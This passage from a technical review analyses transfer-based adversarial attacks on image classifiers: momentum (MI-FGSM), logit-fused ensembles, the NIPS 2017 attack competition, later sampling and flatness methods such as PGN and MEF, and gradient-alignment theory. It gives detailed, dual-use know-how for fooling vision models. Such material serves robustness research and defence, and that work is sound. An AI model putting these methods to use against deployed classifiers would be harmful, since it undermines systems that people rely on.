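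The adversarially trained models were much harder to fool. Momentum again more than doubled the average success rate, but only from 7 to 17 percent. Momentum also helped the L2 version of the attack, which had a correspondingly larger overall budget. Images crafted on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 39.9 percent of the time without momentum and 67.6 percent with it.

### Does momentum escape poor local maxima?

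Dong and colleagues ran several tests to explain why the method works. In the first, they varied μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, again with Inception v3 as the surrogate. Transfer to the three other ordinary networks peaked at about μ = 1.

The formula helps explain the fall. With μ = 2 and ten steps, the first gradient has a weight of 512 in the final sum and the nine later ones have a combined weight of 511, so the attack mostly keeps going in its initial direction, as FGSM does. With μ = 0, the attack follows only the latest gradient. A roughly even average of the gradients along the path works better than either, but the test doesn't show whether this is because the average avoids peaks specific to the surrogate.

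"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" reports that the cosine between successive steps was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. The paper takes this as evidence that steadier directions help the attack escape local maxima where only the surrogate errs. But momentum would raise this cosine even if the gradients were pure noise, because two successive running sums share all but one of their terms. If ten gradients of equal length were all at right angles, the ninth and tenth sums would still have a cosine of √(9/10), or 0.95. The measurement therefore confirms that momentum steadies the steps, which it does by construction, but doesn't show whether this helps the attack escape local maxima.

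Dong and colleagues also varied the number of steps from one to ten. I-FGSM's transfer rate fell as the steps increased, while MI-FGSM's stayed high, and they wrote that this proved their argument about overfitting. However, the step size was ε/T, so adding steps also made each step smaller. If a pixel's derivative had a random sign at each step, T steps of 16/T would typically change that pixel by 16/√T, which is 11.3 for two steps and 5.1 for ten. More steps therefore meant a closer fit to the surrogate, but also smaller changes to pixels whose derivatives kept changing sign.

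In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) varied the number of steps while holding the step size fixed. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, I-FGSM transferred better as the number of steps increased, and eventually overtook FGSM. If extra steps caused overfitting, the transfer rate should have fallen. They concluded that I-FGSM had transferred badly because it took too few steps.

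Zhang and colleagues also measured how far an attack pushes the true class down the ranking of 1,000 classes. Images that pushed it further down on the surrogate also pushed it further down on the victim, which again goes against the idea that stronger attacks on the surrogate transfer less well. The effect on the victim was modest, however. After 20 steps of size 1, the true class still ranked about 15th on average.

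With the shrinking step size, the decline is real and large. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, attacked Inception v3 with images made on ResNet-50, and I-FGSM's success rate fell from 37.1 percent with two steps to 15.5 percent with twenty. MI-FGSM also got worse with more steps, so momentum delays the problem but doesn't remove it. They attribute this to sign-based steps, which don't shrink as the attack nears a maximum. The derivative approaches zero, but the pixel still moves by the full α and overshoots. At the usual ten steps, MI-FGSM reached 36.3 percent, about twice I-FGSM's 18.5 percent but about the same as I-FGSM with two steps.

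Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) tested the "larger perturbation" reading most directly, in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 16, which limits the largest change to any pixel value. Images from PGD, a close relative of I-FGSM that usually starts from a random point, typically had a root mean square change of about 7, or about 12 with momentum. They then ran seven optimisation methods, with and without momentum, and stopped each when the root mean square change reached 15. For all four surrogates, nearly all the methods transferred about equally well to nine victims.

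In another experiment, each attack ran until it reached the same loss on the surrogate. The momentum attack changed the images less than plain gradient descent did, and it transferred worse. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that momentum finds inherently better directions.

The comparison at a root mean square change of 15 is limited because nearly every pixel must be close to the budget of 16, which leaves the attacks little to differ in except the signs of their changes. The size of the change also can't fully explain transfer. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full 16, so no attack within the budget can make a larger change, yet Zhang and colleagues' I-FGSM eventually transferred better.

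The two explanations, steadier steps and greater distance from the original image, also overlap. When the size of each step is fixed, an attack can end up further from the original image only if its steps point in more similar directions. The L2 experiments don't separate the explanations either, because the change reaches the full budget only if every step goes in the same direction. Dong and colleagues needed to show that steadier steps help by more than the extra distance they cover, but their tests did not compare attacks at equal distance.

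The explanation also attributes poor transfer to both poor local maxima and overfitting, which are in tension. An attack stuck at a poor local maximum has optimised too little, because the surrogate's loss could be higher, whereas an attack that overfits has optimised too well for the surrogate. I-FGSM fools the surrogate nearly every time, so if its maxima are poor, they are poor for attacking the victim. None of the tests located such a maximum or showed MI-FGSM leaving one. It remains plausible that momentum helps the attack escape local maxima, but the evidence that it makes larger perturbations, and that these transfer better, is much stronger.

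The extra size makes the changes more visible. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) compared altered images with the originals using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is higher when a network's internal features differ more between two sets of images. With both attacks limited to changing each pixel by at most 8, the distance was 11.7 for I-FGSM and 30.3 for MI-FGSM.

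### Fusing logits

For the other half of the analogy, more training data, Dong and colleagues attacked several surrogates at once. Liu and colleagues had averaged the surrogates' probabilities. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits and took the cross-entropy loss of the result:

l(x) = Σₖ wₖ lₖ(x),  J(x, y) = −log softmax(l(x))ᵧ

Here lₖ(x) is the list of logits from surrogate k, and the weights wₖ add up to 1.

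In the earlier case of four surrogates, two of which give the target class a probability of 0.9 and two 0.01, doubling one of the low values adds only 0.0025 to the average probability. If the surrogates all give their remaining probability to the same other class, averaging the logits instead gives the target a probability of 0.23, and doubling one of the low values raises this to 0.26. This gain is about thirteen times as large, so averaging logits directs the attack more toward the surrogates it has not yet fooled.

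Averaging the losses of the separate surrogates is a third option, but an untargeted attack is then driven mostly by the networks it has already fooled. The derivative of a surrogate's loss with respect to the true class's logit is only −0.01 when the surrogate still gives that class a probability of 0.99, but −0.99 when the probability has fallen to 0.01. With fused logits, all surrogates share one probability, so the derivative for each surrogate differs only by its weight in the ensemble.

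Dong and colleagues compared all three by holding out each of the four ordinary networks in turn and attacking the other three with MI-FGSM at a budget of 16. The table shows the held-out network's error rate.

| Held-out victim | Average of logits | Average of probabilities | Average of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Inception v4 | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
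| ResNet-152 | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Fusing logits worked best against every victim model, but only by a few percentage points. Momentum and the extra surrogates made a much larger difference. Without momentum, attacks using three surrogates with fused logits fooled Inception v3 on 72.1 percent of the images, compared with 26.7 to 37.8 percent for attacks using a single surrogate.

MI-FGSM also worked to some extent on adversarially trained victims. With six surrogates and 20 steps, it fooled the three robust networks with 37.6, 40.3 and 23.3 percent of the images, about twice the rates without momentum. In each case the surrogates included the other two robust networks, so the attacker had access to models closely related to the victim.

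### Targeted attacks at three times the budget

Dong and colleagues give the formulas for targeted attacks in their main text but put the experiments in an appendix. They accepted the 2016 finding that targeted attacks made on a single surrogate almost never transfer on ImageNet, so they tested only ensembles. They held out each of the seven networks in turn, attacked the other six together for 20 steps, and counted how often the held-out network gave the target class.

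The targeted experiments also used a budget of 48, three times the 16 used in the untargeted ones. A mid-grey pixel with a value of 128 could therefore change to anything from 80 to 176, well beyond the faint noise that a budget of 16 allows.

| Held-out victim | Target class, I-FGSM | Target class, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 9.0% | 17.6% |
| Inception v4 | 7.0% | 15.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 7.3% | 16.1% |
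| ResNet-152 | 3.3% | 11.4% |
| Three adversarially trained networks | 0.1 to 0.4% | 0.2 to 0.9% |

The attacks other than FGSM reached the target on the surrogates at least 99.5 percent of the time. FGSM failed on every model, reaching the target at most 0.5 percent of the time even on the surrogates.

Momentum at least doubled the targeted attack's success rate on most of the ordinary victim models. But the targeted attack still averaged only 15 percent, while the untargeted attack with fused logits averaged 79 percent with half as many surrogates, half as many steps and a third of the budget. The appendix contains no targeted results at a budget of 16, so it doesn't show the gap under equal conditions, which was presumably larger. Later work found that with a single surrogate at that budget, momentum alone barely helps targeted attacks.

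Momentum helped less when the budget limited the overall length of the change. With a limit equivalent to moving every pixel by 48, momentum raised the target rate on Inception v3 only from 17.8 to 21.0 percent, and the best result on a robust network was 2 percent. Dong and colleagues described targeted attacks on such networks as an open problem.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

The competition that produced the standard test images was also the first test of MI-FGSM against defences that its inventors had not chosen. Teams submitted programs, and Google Brain ran every attack against every defence. The final round, which closed on October 1, 2017, had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences, according to the report by Kurakin and colleagues.

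Attackers could not query the defences while making their images. The organisers chose the budget at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 for each batch of 100 images, and each program had 500 seconds per batch. An attack earned a point each time a defence misclassified one of its images. In the targeted track, it earned a point only if the defence put the image in the assigned class. The final score was the share of possible points that the attack earned.

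Dong and colleagues, competing as TSAIL, came first in both attack tracks.

| Track | TSAIL | Second place | Third place | Organisers' best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.774 | 0.346 (FGSM) |
| Targeted | 0.402 | 0.369 | 0.368 | 0.200 (I-FGSM, 20 steps) |

In the untargeted track, TSAIL ran ten steps of MI-FGSM with μ = 1 on the fused logits of eight surrogates, four of them adversarially trained. The result supports the combined method but is weak evidence for momentum in particular, because Sangxia Huang finished only half a point behind on a scale of 100 without using momentum. Huang attacked seven surrogates with I-FGSM and applied small random rotations, shifts and similar distortions to the image before computing each gradient. Huang's lowest success rate against any single defence was 34 percent, compared with 14 percent for TSAIL.

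TSAIL's targeted win is not evidence that targeted attacks transfer, because the team had aimed at models in common use. At the smallest perturbation budget, it gave two thirds of the weight to a publicly available, adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. The organisers used the same network as their baseline defence, and the second-placed team in the defence track built its entry on it, adding random resizing and padding.

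TSAIL also changed the update for this track. The program divided each new gradient by its standard deviation, then rounded the running sum to whole numbers and clipped it to the range −2 to 2, instead of taking its sign. Each pixel value could therefore stay the same or change by α or 2α, which gave the attack more freedom than using the sign.

Other leading teams had the same trouble with transfer. Huang also came second in the targeted track, but concluded that the targeted attack "does not transfer well and is not robust". The random distortions that had helped the untargeted attack made the targeted one much worse, even on the surrogates. Models still tended to misclassify the resulting images, but not as the target class.

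The third-placed team, FatFingers, ran ten-step targeted attacks on 1,000 images from single surrogates against many individual networks. The attacks reduced the victims' accuracy, but almost none of the images were classified as the target class. The team therefore attacked an ensemble and found that averaging the surrogates' losses worked better for targeted attacks than averaging their probabilities. In the untargeted experiments of Dong and colleagues, averaging losses had been the worst of the three options. A possible reason for the difference is that, in a targeted attack, when a surrogate gives the target class a probability near zero, the derivative of its loss with respect to that class's logit is near −1, so the attack concentrates on the networks it has not yet fooled.

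## Later momentum methods under one common test

Momentum helps least against victims whose design differs most from the surrogate's. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding momentum raised the untargeted error rate from 36.5 to 57.9 percent on VGG-16, but only from 7.5 to 14.5 percent on ViT, a vision transformer. The benchmark also tests more than twenty later attacks, most of which modify the momentum update. The best of them, MEF, reaches error rates of 95.3 percent on VGG-16 and 68.4 percent on ViT.

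### What goes into the running sum

The main successors keep MI-FGSM's step, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁), and change only what they add to the running sum:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + dₜ / ‖dₜ‖₁

In MI-FGSM, dₜ is the gradient at the current image, ∇J(xₜ, y).

NI-FGSM uses a form of momentum that comes from the mathematician Yurii Nesterov. The running sum will carry the image further in the same direction anyway, so the attack computes the gradient a little way ahead:

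dₜ = ∇J(xₜ + α · μ · gₜ, y)

If the loss starts to fall at the look-ahead point, NI-FGSM corrects its direction one step earlier than MI-FGSM. As written, though, the formula puts that point almost exactly at the current image. Dividing by the L1 norm makes the gradient's absolute values sum to 1 across 150,528 pixel values, so with α = 1.6 even nine accumulated gradients would shift the average pixel by at most 0.0001. The look-ahead only matters if the code divides by the average absolute derivative instead of the sum. This choice doesn't affect MI-FGSM, which uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient. The benchmark's code presumably divides by the average, since NI-FGSM fools VGG-16 clearly more often than MI-FGSM does.

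VMI-FGSM looks around the image in all directions. It samples random points near xₜ, typically 20 of them within 24 of each pixel value, and compares their average gradient with the gradient at xₜ itself:

V(xₜ) = average of ∇J(x′, y) over the samples x′ − ∇J(xₜ, y)

This difference is called the gradient variance, although it isn't a variance in the statistical sense. Wang and colleagues write the update as dₜ = ∇J(xₜ, y) + V(xₜ), so the gradient at xₜ cancels and only the neighbourhood average remains. According to *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the attack instead uses V from the previous step, so the current gradient does not cancel.

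EMI-FGSM samples along a single line, the direction of the previous averaged gradient:

dₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇J(xₜ + cᵢ · dₜ₋₁, y)

The attack usually samples 11 points, with the coefficients cᵢ spaced evenly from −7 to 7, so it covers points both behind and ahead of the current image.

### Penalising steep slopes and looking for weak spots

PGN, the attack that Ge and colleagues propose, starts from a different aim. It looks for an image where the surrogate's loss is high and the slope around it is gentle, by maximising

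J(x′, y) − λ · ‖∇J(x′, y)‖₂

at random points x′ near the current image. To follow the gradient of the second term exactly, the attack would need the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, which has more than 22 billion entries for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. But it needs only the product of the Hessian with one direction, and the difference between two gradients approximates that. If x* lies a small step downhill from x′, the whole expression has a gradient of roughly

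(1 − δ) · ∇J(x′, y) + δ · ∇J(x*, y), with δ = λ/α

Ge and colleagues set δ to 0.5, which makes this an average of the two gradients. Suppose one pixel's derivative is 3 at x′. If it is 5 slightly downhill, the climb is levelling off, and the average of 4 gives the pixel more weight than the gradient at x′ alone would. If it is 1 downhill, the climb is getting steeper, and the pixel's weight drops to 2. The attack therefore favours directions that lead onto a plateau. To get dₜ, PGN averages this quantity over 20 random points, within 48 of each pixel value, so each step takes 40 gradients, two per point.

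MEF, from Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, tries to raise the loss where it is weakest nearby. Its objective is

max over x of [ min over c near x of ( average J(x′, y) over x′ near c ) ]

Here each pixel value of c may differ from that of x by up to 32, and each pixel value of x′ may differ from that of c by up to 2.4. In practice the attack draws 20 random points around the image, shifts each by 2.4 per pixel, and averages the normalised gradients at the shifted points. It chooses the shifts using gradients from the previous step, so it computes only one gradient per point.

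The shifts should lower the loss. The paper's listing of the sampling procedure subtracts the sign of the gradient, but its listing of the full attack adds it. This may be a misprint. If the code follows the second listing, the shifts usually raise the loss, and a search for weak spots can't explain why MEF works.

### An adaptive step size, December 2025

The AdaMI attack of Tao and colleagues leaves the running sum alone and replaces the sign function. For each pixel value it keeps a moving average of the squared running sum, and divides by the square root:

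sₜ₊₁ = β · sₜ + (1 − β) · gₜ₊₁²,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + αₜ · gₜ₊₁ / √sₜ₊₁ }

When β = 0, the fraction is g/|g|, the sign of g, so the direction is the same as in MI-FGSM. With a larger β, a pixel moves less when its entry in the running sum has recently shrunk. If that entry is 0.4 in the first two steps and 0.1 in the third, and β = 0.5, the third step moves the pixel by only 0.39αₜ. These smaller steps address the overshooting that fixed steps cause near a maximum. Tao and colleagues prove that the method converges when the loss is concave, though the loss of a real network generally isn't.

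The gains are small. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate and a budget of 8, this modification raised the error rate on VGG-16 from 47.2 to 51.5 percent for MI-FGSM, and by only 0.3 percentage points each for VMI-FGSM, EMI-FGSM and PGN.

### The untargeted results

The benchmark tests every attack under the same settings. The table shows error rates in percent. Its last column averages the rates for the seven ordinary victims and excludes the surrogate, which the benchmark includes in its own averages. The gradient counts follow the settings of Ge and colleagues and of Qiu and colleagues.

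| Attack | Gradients per step | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Average of seven victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 34.3 |
| NI-FGSM | 1 | 66.5 | 38.9 | 15.4 | 37.6 |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 54.6 |
| EMI-FGSM | 11 | 84.7 | 64.3 | 25.2 | 58.3 |
| PGN | 40 | 88.7 | 85.5 | 50.1 | 75.7 |
| MEF | 20 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 86.7 |

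Momentum added about 15 points to the average. Compared with momentum alone, VMI-FGSM added 20 points, MEF added 52, and the look-ahead of NI-FGSM added only 3, so the large gains came from attacks that combine gradients from many nearby points.

The location of those points also seems to matter. EMI-FGSM, which samples along one line, beats VMI-FGSM by 14 percentage points on VGG-16 but loses to it by 7 on ViT. RAP, a 2022 attack that computes the gradient at a nearby point of low loss, is also strong on VGG-16, at 87.8 percent, and weak on ViT, at 23.8 percent. PGN and MEF sample at random in all directions and do much better on ViT.

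The ranking also holds with Inception v3 as the surrogate instead of ResNet-50. In that test, with ResNet-50 as a victim, Qiu and colleagues measured success rates of 54.6 percent for MI-FGSM, 69.6 for VMI-FGSM, 84.6 for PGN and 85.8 for ten-step MEF.

The benchmark also includes five defended models. One of them, HGD, uses a trained denoiser to clean the image before classifying it. Against HGD, MEF raised the error rate from MI-FGSM's 17.9 percent to 86.7 percent. Against the adversarially trained network, it raised the rate only from 40.6 to 47.6 percent, so most of the progress has been against ordinary networks and defences designed to remove the perturbation.

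Newer attacks are often no better than VMI-FGSM. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks that the benchmark lists after it, ten have a lower overall average, and three of those also score below MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons, in which a new attack looks good because its designers left out strong earlier ones. That is probably right, but the ranking is a little harsh on methods that need little computation. IE-FGSM, for example, scores lower than VMI-FGSM but uses a tenth of the computation, because it averages the gradients at just two points per step.

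### Why a flat maximum might transfer

Papers proposing recent attacks mostly attribute the attacks' success to flatness. The idea comes from model training, where researchers have long suspected that a network generalises better if its loss stays low when the weights change slightly. New data shifts the loss surface a little, which raises the loss only slightly if the surface is flat around the trained weights.

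For an attack, the surface is the loss as a function of the image, and a change of model corresponds to the new data. Near a maximum, the loss falls by about k · s² / 2 at a distance s, where k is the curvature. If the victim's loss curve has the same shape as the surrogate's but is shifted by 0.5 units, a sharp peak with a loss of 6 and k = 40 on the surrogate drops by 5, to 1, on the victim. A flatter maximum with a loss of 4 and k = 4 drops by 0.5, to 3.5, so it works better on the victim despite being worse on the surrogate.

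The average gradient over a neighbourhood is the gradient of the average loss over that neighbourhood, so an attack that follows it climbs a smoothed version of the loss surface, where narrow peaks mostly disappear. VMI-FGSM and EMI-FGSM, which use averaged gradients, may therefore find flatter regions without a flatness term.

Ge and colleagues tested the hypothesis by adding a penalty on the slope at one random nearby point. This raised the average success rate on seven victim models by 5.3 points for I-FGSM and 7.2 for MI-FGSM. These gains support the hypothesis, but they are far smaller than the 41 points by which the complete PGN attack beats MI-FGSM in the benchmark. GNP, which also penalises the slope but doesn't average over random samples, beats MI-FGSM there by only 8 points, so most of PGN's advantage seems to come from the sampling.

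The FEM attack maximises the average loss over random neighbours and has no slope penalty. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, it still beat PGN on Inception v3, with a success rate of 89.4 percent against 86.3, but PGN did better on ViT, with 51.4 percent against 43.1.

### Measuring flatness directly

Qiu and colleagues also measured how flat the surrogate's loss was around the finished images. They sampled 128 points around each image, with every pixel value within 32 of the original, and averaged the absolute change in loss. The next table shows some of their measurements for ResNet-50 alongside the error rates on Inception v3.

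| Attack | Average change in loss nearby | Error rate on Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| MEF, 10 steps | 2.20 | 90.6% |
| MEF, 20 steps | 2.34 | 95.1% |
| TPA | 2.71 | 60.5% |
| PGN | 2.93 | 86.3% |
| FEM | 12.20 | 89.4% |
| RAP | 15.98 | 70.2% |
| EMI-FGSM | 25.57 | 75.0% |
| VMI-FGSM | 29.03 | 72.8% |
| GNP | 50.49 | 69.8% |

Flatter images tend to transfer better. Across the eleven attacks that Qiu and colleagues measured, the rank correlation between flatness and transfer is 0.63, or 0.87 without TPA. TPA is a serious exception because its images are slightly flatter than PGN's but fool Inception v3 26 percentage points less often. FEM's images are four times less flat than PGN's but fool the model slightly more often.

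One reason may be that this measure depends on how high the loss is as well as how flat it is. Cross-entropy loss can't go below zero, so if an image has a loss of 3, the loss nearby can't be more than 3 lower, however jagged the surface is. An attack that barely raises the loss will therefore produce images that look flat by this measure. The hypothesis requires the loss to be both high and flat, and the flatness figure alone can't show whether it is.

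Fan, Li and colleagues, who are sceptical of the flatness hypothesis, proposed TPA in *Transferability Bound Theory*. The paper derives an upper limit on the expected squared difference between the victim's loss and the surrogate's at the adversarial image. The limit depends on how much the models already differ on the original image, the slope of the surrogate's loss at the adversarial image, and its curvature there. A gentle slope makes only one of these three parts small, so flatness in that sense can't guarantee transfer. TPA is meant to reduce slope and curvature together by penalising the average slope in a neighbourhood of the image. Its poor result in the table suggests that this isn't enough either. The upper limit is also weak evidence about the true difference, which can rise while the limit falls.

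Qiu and colleagues answer with their own limit and conclude from it that flatness is "necessary and sufficient" for better transfer in practice. Their theorem doesn't support this. It uses the flatness around the original image, which is fixed whatever the attacker does, whereas MEF flattens the loss around the adversarial image. The limit also includes the average difference between the two models' derivatives, which may be the larger problem. And they dismiss the higher-order terms, saying the perturbation is much shorter than 1. But a full perturbation of a 299 by 299 image at ε = 16 has a Euclidean length of about 32, even with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and Euclidean length is how their definition of flatness measures derivatives.

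Some newer attacks keep the flatness hypothesis but measure flatness differently. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (Long, 2025) adds a curvature term, on the grounds that RAP and PGN control only the slope. *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack* (Tao, Peng and Wang, 2026) also penalises low-loss points along the path from the current image to a local minimum of the loss.

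### Cost, baselines and visible changes

The strong attacks also use far more computation. Over ten steps, MI-FGSM computes 10 gradients, MEF 200 and PGN 400. Tao and colleagues timed MI-FGSM at 21 seconds and NCS, an attack with the same name as MEF's sampling step, at 288.

But extra gradients alone don't explain the ranking. VMI-FGSM uses about as many as MEF and does much worse. When Qiu and colleagues ran MEF for 20 steps to match PGN's 400 gradients, MEF averaged 94.8 percent on ordinary networks and PGN averaged 88.2 percent. Raising MEF's samples from 5 to 20 per step added only 6.4 points. None of these comparisons includes a version of MI-FGSM with an equal gradient budget, such as one that averages 20 gradients at randomly shifted images. Including one would show how much the more elaborate methods add to plain averaging.

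The choice of baseline and test images can matter even more. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the victim, Fan and colleagues report an error rate of 68.6 percent for MI-FGSM and 98.7 percent for TPA, a gain of 30 points. Qiu and colleagues used the same surrogate and victim designs and the same budget, but their rates were 50.5 and 60.5 percent, a gain of 10 points. Fan and colleagues used twice as many steps, but found that this changed their results by less than a point. They also tested on 10,000 random ImageNet pictures. If these included pictures that the victims already misclassified, all their rates would be too high, but that wouldn't explain the larger gain.

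Larger changes to the image may also explain some of the progress, as they probably did for momentum. Tao and colleagues' measurements at a budget of 8 are consistent with this. The Fréchet Inception Distance from the original images was 30 for MI-FGSM, 40 for VMI-FGSM, 43 for EMI-FGSM, 56 for PGN and 61 for NCS, and the error rate on VGG-16 rose in the same order, from 47.2 to 75.6 percent. RAP is an exception, with a distance of 68 but less transfer than PGN. The distance doesn't directly measure perturbation size, so a test at equal size, like the one Chen and colleagues ran for momentum in 2021, would be more convincing.

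Targeted attacks transfer far less often than untargeted ones, even for methods with very high untargeted rates. In Fan and colleagues' own tests, with ResNet-50 as the source model, TPA made VGG-19 misclassify 98.8 percent of images but produce the chosen class on only 13.2 percent. MI-FGSM's rates were 82.0 and 0.8 percent.

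## What the angle between two models' gradients predicts

Every attack described so far follows the surrogate's gradient in the hope that the victim's loss will rise too. For one small step, the size of that rise depends on the perturbation budget, the size of the victim's gradient, and the angle between the two models' gradients. Only the angle involves both models, so much of the research on transfer has tried to measure it. The angle predicts fairly well which surrogates do better on average, but it predicts results on single images much less accurately and can't by itself explain why targeted attacks fail.

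### The victim's loss after one step

Let ĝ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the image and g the gradient of the victim's. The linear approximation behind FGSM applies to the victim as well, so a small change η raises its loss by about Σᵢ gᵢηᵢ. Suppose the budget ε limits the Euclidean length of the change. The attacker then moves the full distance along the surrogate's gradient:

η = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖₂

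Putting this into the sum gives the change in the victim's loss:

Δℓ ≈ ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖₂ = ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. An attacker who could see inside the victim would step along g itself and raise the loss by ε‖g‖₂. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers. This derivation comes from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*

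FGSM and its successors take sign steps, η = ε · sign(ĝ), which change the victim's loss by

Δℓ ≈ ε · Σᵢ sign(ĝᵢ) · gᵢ

Each pixel value adds ε|gᵢ| if the two models' derivatives have the same sign and subtracts it if they don't. Let a be the share of the victim's total absolute derivative, ‖g‖₁, that lies on pixels where the signs agree. Then

Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖g‖₁ · (2a − 1)

Suppose the surrogate's derivatives for three pixels are 0.020, −0.005 and 0.001, and the victim's are 0.010, 0.004 and 0.002. The signs differ only at the second pixel, which accounts for a quarter of the victim's total absolute gradient of 0.016, so a = 0.75. With ε = 16, the victim's loss rises by 16 × 0.016 × 0.5 = 0.128, half the increase from a white-box step. The loss still rises when the surrogate has the wrong sign for almost half of the victim's gradient, and a = 0.51 is enough for 2 percent of the white-box increase.

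### Why a cosine of 0.02 can be enough

In 2016, Liu and colleagues measured cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of different ImageNet networks and called the gradients almost orthogonal. The cosine between two random directions in N dimensions is a sum of N products, each typically about 1/N in size and with a random sign, so the sum is typically about √N × 1/N = 1/√N. For an image with 150,528 values this is about 0.0026, so a cosine of 0.02 is nearly eight times the typical random value.

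That rules out chance, but the victim's loss also has to rise far enough to change its answer. We can check this roughly with the 2016 figures, where white-box images with an RMSD of 1.2 to 1.6 fooled the surrogate every time and the images that transferred well had an RMSD of about 23. If a change of 23 has a cosine of 0.02 to 0.04 with the victim's gradient, its component along that gradient has an RMSD of 0.5 to 0.9, which is between a third and three quarters of what the white-box attack used. So the measured cosines are about the right order of magnitude, though they look a little too small to explain an 80 percent transfer rate. The white-box attack may have changed the images more than it needed to, and the later steps of the transfer attack may have been better aligned with the victim's gradient than the first.

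Local noise in the gradients also lowers the measured cosine. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) compared gradients at copies of the same ImageNet photograph, with random changes of at most 1 to each pixel value. The stable part of the gradient made up about 50% of its squared length in ResNet-50 and 63% in DenseNet-121, and the rest was noise. If the noise in one network is unrelated to the noise in the other, it multiplies their cosine by √(0.50 × 0.63) = 0.56, so a cosine of 0.07 between the stable parts would be measured as 0.04. This fits the finding of Wu and colleagues that averaging a surrogate's gradient over noisy copies brings it closer to the victim's. But removing this noise would only about double the cosine, so the networks' gradients would still be far from parallel.

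### The same step as a success and a failure

The formula gives the change in the loss, but an attack's success depends on which logit is highest. Suppose a victim model gives the true class a logit of 10, the runner-up 8 and the target class 2, and a targeted step computed on the surrogate changes them by −3, +0.5 and +4. The probabilities below ignore all other classes.

| Class | Logit before | Change | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
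|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 10 | −3 | 7 | 0.880 | 0.171 |
| Runner-up | 8 | +0.5 | 8.5 | 0.119 | 0.766 |
| Target | 2 | +4 | 6 | 0.0003 | 0.063 |

The victim model now predicts the runner-up class, so the attack succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one, even though the target's logit rose the most. The loss for the target class fell from 8.1 to 2.8, which means its probability is about 200 times what it was.

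If the logits kept changing at the same rates, the runner-up would overtake the true class after 0.57 of this step, and the target would overtake the runner-up after 1.71 steps. The targeted attack has to go three times as far, so with a fixed budget it would need a cosine about three times as high.

This threefold difference hardly matters on the surrogate. If the two gradients have the same length and a cosine of 0.04, a small step along the surrogate's gradient has 25 times as much effect on the surrogate as on the victim, so the attack can reach even a distant class by a wide margin. The margin on the victim is small, so the extra distance can decide whether the attack succeeds. A targeted attack can therefore fail to transfer even if targeted gradients are as well aligned as untargeted ones. Targeted gradients may also be less well aligned, but none of the ImageNet cosines in this section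 measures that.

The victim's runner-up class can also block a targeted attack. The gradient of the target's loss pushes each other class down in proportion to the probability that the surrogate gives it. If the surrogate gives the victim's runner-up a probability of 0.001, the attack hardly pushes that class down. The attacker can't see the victim's logits and so doesn't know which class to suppress. An untargeted attack avoids this problem because it succeeds if any other class overtakes the true one.

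### Three quantities in two-class problems

Demontis and colleagues tested whether the terms of the formula predict transfer in practice. They measured the size of the victim's input gradient, the cosine between the two gradients, and a third quantity that the formula leaves out, the variability of the surrogate's loss:

V(x, y) = E[ℓ(x, y)²] − E[ℓ(x, y)]²

The averages are over surrogates trained on different samples of the same kind of data. If the loss at an image changes a lot with the training sample, its peaks probably move too, and an attack that reaches a peak of one surrogate's loss may end up where the victim's loss has no peak.

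Demontis and colleagues ran their experiments on handwritten eights and nines from MNIST, and on Android apps that were either malicious or harmless. Each task has two classes and therefore one possible wrong answer, so the study can't separate untargeted from targeted attacks. They trained five kinds of model: linear and nonlinear support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and small neural networks. Each kind had a strongly and a weakly regularised version, where regularisation penalises complicated functions during training. For the digits, they trained the victim and the surrogate on separate sets of 5,900 images each, and repeated the experiment ten times.

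Strongly regularised victims had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack, as the formula predicts. But this comparison only works between models of the same kind. The weakly regularised logistic model had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable, partly because the size of a gradient depends on the scale of a model's scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes the gradient of the loss in this study ten times as large without changing the model's answers.

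Strongly regularised models also made better surrogates. The significance tests imply that, for each of the five kinds of model, the strongly regularised surrogate did better in all ten repetitions on the digits and in at least nine of ten on the malware. On the digits, attacks from these surrogates transferred about as well when the surrogates were trained on only a fifth of the data. The surrogates' losses varied less from one training sample to another.

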